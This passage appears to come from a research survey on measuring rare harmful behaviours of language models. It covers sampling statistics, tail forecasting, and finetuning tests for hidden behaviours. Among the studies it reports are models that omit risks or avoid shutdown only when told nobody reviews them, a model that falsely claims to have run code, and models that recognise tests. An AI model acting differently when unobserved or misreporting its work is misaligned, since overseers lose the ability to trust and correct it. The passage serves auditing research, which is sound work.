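The required ratio $\tau$ depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, Kaur's rule sets $\tau$ at 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts for a 1% harm rate and 92,097 for a 0.01% rate.

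A better search is often a more efficient way to gather evidence that a model is acceptable than writing more prompts. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a search finds harm in a risky model and $q_0$ the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of $n$ independent failed searches is then $[(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)]^n$. Suppose a team of experts would find harm in 90% of risky models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails once, the odds that the model is risky fall by a factor of nine. Matching this with a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also find harm in 85% of acceptable models, even five independent failures would reduce the odds by a factor of only 7.6.

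These rates are illustrative, and real ones are difficult to measure. Researchers could estimate $q_1$ by running the search on models known to have the behaviour, such as those in AuditBench. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires models known to be acceptable.

All these calculations assume that the trials are approximately independent. Test sets often contain many variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation safely will probably handle the others safely too. If the prompts come in groups of $m$ and the results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is roughly

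$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. Similarly, an expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

A test that records only whether each reply was harmful doesn't show how likely each prompt was to draw a harmful reply. Two prompts may both have drawn safe replies, even though one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of drawing a harmful one and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. Jones and colleagues use these chances, called elicitation probabilities, to forecast the highest elicitation probability among many more prompts.

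They first turn each probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share of prompts above a high score follows

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They estimate $a$ and $b$ from the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to $1/n$ gives the score that one prompt in $n$ will exceed, and converting it back gives a probability:

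$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

For a simplified example with two points instead of ten, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Making the prompts ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, each further factor of ten shrinks it by another third, to about 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst prompt in 10,000 should therefore draw the behaviour about once in 460 replies, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60. A test with 1,000 prompts and one reply to each would almost certainly have missed the behaviour.

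In the main experiments, a version of Claude wrote queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates, which give false reassurance, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

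To save computing time, most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, although a model could phrase the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test that sampled whole replies, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. That test was probably easier, because a behaviour has to be fairly common to appear in the few hundred replies sampled per query.

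The method has been checked only on forecasts for prompt sets up to 1,000 times the size of the test set. A forecast for billions of messages would have to extrapolate much further. The method also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

### Estimating very small probabilities

Forecasting the behaviour of whole replies requires the elicitation probabilities of individual prompts, which can be too small to measure by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gave five small chat models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 replies per request from each model. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. Over the 10,000 samples, Llama gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

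To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model with a steering vector and sample from that instead. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the chances that the original and the unsafe version give reply $x$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, they estimate the original's rate from $k$ replies as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

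Suppose half of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and the ratio $p/q$ for those replies averages one in 5,000. The original model's rate of harmful replies is then about one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling, but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

As with the propensity bound, the estimate can be far too low if the unsafe version rarely produces the kind of harmful reply the original would give. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing the two models' probabilities, or by switching from the unsafe version to the original after the first few tokens.

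Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request could change the probability of the behaviour by several orders of magnitude. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for one request about demeaning people because of their gender rose from zero to 14% with a different wording. An estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the behaviour will occur in use. Estimates for many prompts were more useful. Those for 30% of 7,725 rewordings gave a good prediction of the worst cases among the rest.

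Liu and colleagues do not use the unsafe version. Their program writes many replies to one prompt in parallel and pauses at intervals to compare them. It uses the model's internal activations to group the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in the behaviour, then gives each group about the same number of continuations. For example, suppose two of 100 unfinished replies, each with a weight of 0.01, seem to be heading towards harm. The program continues with 50 copies from each group, so the copies of the two suspicious replies split their combined weight of 0.02 and get 0.0004 each. If five of them turn out harmful and no others do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. At that rate, ordinary sampling of 100 replies would usually find no harmful ones. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the replies, although poor grouping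 makes it less precise.

Another approach, *low-probability estimation*, estimates how likely a random input is to make a model produce a particular output when the model always picks its top-scoring token. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tested methods for this on three small models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code, and for each chose 256 target tokens that the models produced with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, but allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

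Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target token and correct for how unlikely those inputs are, while the other two don't need to find such an input. The better of the latter two, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the final activations for many ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ artificial ones, and calculates the share that would produce the target token. This works well only if the two parts are close to independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

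Both search methods did better than QLD, and the fourth method was barely better than always guessing the same number. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that don't search. Their example is a model that computes a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length number calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers.

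Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how well the ranking would hold up in practice. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1.$$

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high gets 1.4, and an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor wouldn't know those probabilities, and without the adjustment the search methods often return zero for the rarest tokens.

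Parulekar and Liu propose a loss function that stays finite when the estimate is zero, and a new method that explores artificial activations in stages, each closer to producing the target token. The method estimates the token's probability by multiplying together the chances of passing each stage. When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, it beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be acceptable in a safety audit, since an overestimate leads to extra checks, while an underestimate may lead to the release of a dangerous model.

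Both studies used tiny models and single-token outputs. They show that activations contain information about outputs too rare to sample, but neither tested the methods on a behaviour such as deceiving a user over several messages.

### Behaviours that need a particular context

How often users meet a behaviour depends on two probabilities:

$$P(\text{behaviour}) = P(\text{context}) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{context}).$$

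A behaviour can be rare because few prompts trigger it, or because the model seldom shows it even on prompts that can. Suppose a model invents a source in one reply in 100,000, whatever the subject. It also leaves out safety warnings in nearly every reply, but only when its instructions say that nobody will review its answers. If researchers test it on a million ordinary prompts without such instructions, they will see about ten invented sources and no missing warnings. With ten million prompts, they would see about 100 invented sources but still no missing warnings.

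The rule of three doesn't prevent this mistake. After a million clean replies, researchers could correctly say that the model leaves out warnings in fewer than three replies per million on prompts like those they tested. As Kaur points out, a clean result on one set of inputs puts no limit on the rate for another, unless researchers have reason to think the two are alike. Forecasting from elicitation probabilities has the same problem, because no test prompt comes close to producing the behaviour. Researchers have to vary the context, or find a test that works without the triggering context.

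### Limited-parameter finetuning

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose a test of this kind. Finetuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They reason that if a model already shows a behaviour in some narrow context, a small change should be enough to make it appear everywhere, because the model has less to learn than one without the behaviour.

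The auditor collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains a copy of the model on them, usually for 100 steps. The training can change only a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of the trainable parameters, the numbers that finetuning would normally adjust. A judge then scores how strongly the copy shows the behaviour on new prompts. The auditor repeats this with other fractions, including all the trainable parameters, and calculates the *recovered elicitability*:

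$$R = \frac{\text{score after training the fraction } p}{\text{score after training all of them}}.$$

An $R$ near 1 means the small fraction was enough. To interpret the result, the auditor needs to compare it with results for a similar model believed not to have the behaviour, or for other behaviours in the same model.

| Model tested | Suspected behaviour | Comparison | Fraction with clear separation |
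|---|---|---|---|
| Five altered versions of Qwen3-8B | One each of sycophancy, omitting risks, laziness, avoiding shutdown and impulsive advice | Five matched versions without the behaviour | Mostly 3–10% |
| Seven AuditBench versions of Qwen3-14B | Behaviours related to the implanted ones | Ordinary Qwen3-14B | 10–20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Apparent distress in long conversations | Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B | 15–25% |
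| Gemma 3 27B | Apparent distress in long conversations | Answering in Greek; constantly mentioning birds | 5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claiming to have run code that it didn't run | Lashing out in anger; recommending hard drugs | 5% |

The altered versions of Qwen3-8B misbehave only when they are told in their instructions that nobody reviews their replies. Kane and colleagues first tried ten kinds of attack on all ten models, with 100 replies per attack. The attacks didn't distinguish the models with a hidden behaviour from those without one, but limited-parameter finetuning did for all five behaviours. This result is the strongest evidence for the method, because the two models in each pair received the same examples and differed only in that one had the hidden behaviour.

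The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the most relevant to real audits because nobody implanted the behaviour. The WeirdChat search had found prompts that made this model claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. Before finetuning, Kane and colleagues' own test prompts elicited none of the false claims. After they trained 5% of the parameters, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

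Safety training could also explain that difference, because it may make anger and drug advice harder to teach than a false claim about code, whether or not the model has a hidden tendency towards any of them. This objection applies less to the comparison with Greek and birds, since a developer has little reason to train a model against either.

The method also requires an auditor to supply examples of the suspected behaviour, so it is a form of supervised discovery, and its coverage depends on the list of behaviours tested. The examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly. For an AuditBench model that was sceptical of AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used replies that dismissed safety checks and urged a company to release its models quickly. However, they had chosen AuditBench models that showed their behaviours clearly, which may have made the test easier.

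A positive result doesn't reveal the context that triggers the behaviour. The auditor would know that something like it probably belongs in the catalogue, but would have to find the trigger before anyone else could check the entry. Kane and colleagues caution that they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and they don't give its rates of false alarms or missed behaviours. The best fraction also varied between behaviours, so an auditor would have to try several and would need a rule for how large a difference must be to count.

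### Testing on real conversations

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can give it hidden behaviours that are provably infeasible to detect. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI says this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

Conversations from real use help with the second problem and supply contexts that auditors might not think of. Williams and colleagues describe simulations in which an unreleased model continues past conversations. These drew on about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). When asked whether conversations came from a test, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% for traditional test sets. The simulations'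 similarity to real use is a considerable advantage because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the second *International AI Safety Report*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

The simulated conversations can also reveal behaviours that nobody has named. The calculator misuse was new in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI found that its automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. It was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI identified in the real traffic it studied, and one success out of one is weak evidence of high coverage. A behaviour that the auditing method can't recognise would also go unnoticed both before and after release, so it wouldn't count as a miss.

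For known types of misbehaviour, the predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. But rates often change little from one model to the next, so reusing the previous model's rates can also be accurate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with this baseline for GPT-5.4. The simulation was closer for only 11 of 20 types, and its average score was no better. It was more useful for types whose rates had changed by at least half, where it was closer for 8 of 11.

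More realistic tools should reduce the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI has since had another model imitate the tools in simulations of coding agents. At first, a judge comparing a simulated session with a real one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the imitating model access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

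Samples of real traffic can still miss rare behaviours. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that rate would appear about 12,500 times a day. A random sample of one million conversations would miss a behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations about 90% of the time. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests for rare and severe harms. Past conversations may also lack the contexts that matter most for a new model, because people use more capable models in new ways.

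After release, developers can look first at the conversations most likely to contain problems. OpenAI has AI judges search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened, and then work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's specification for its models. This may help reviewers find rare failures sooner, but it would tend to miss behaviours that users enjoy, such as flattery.
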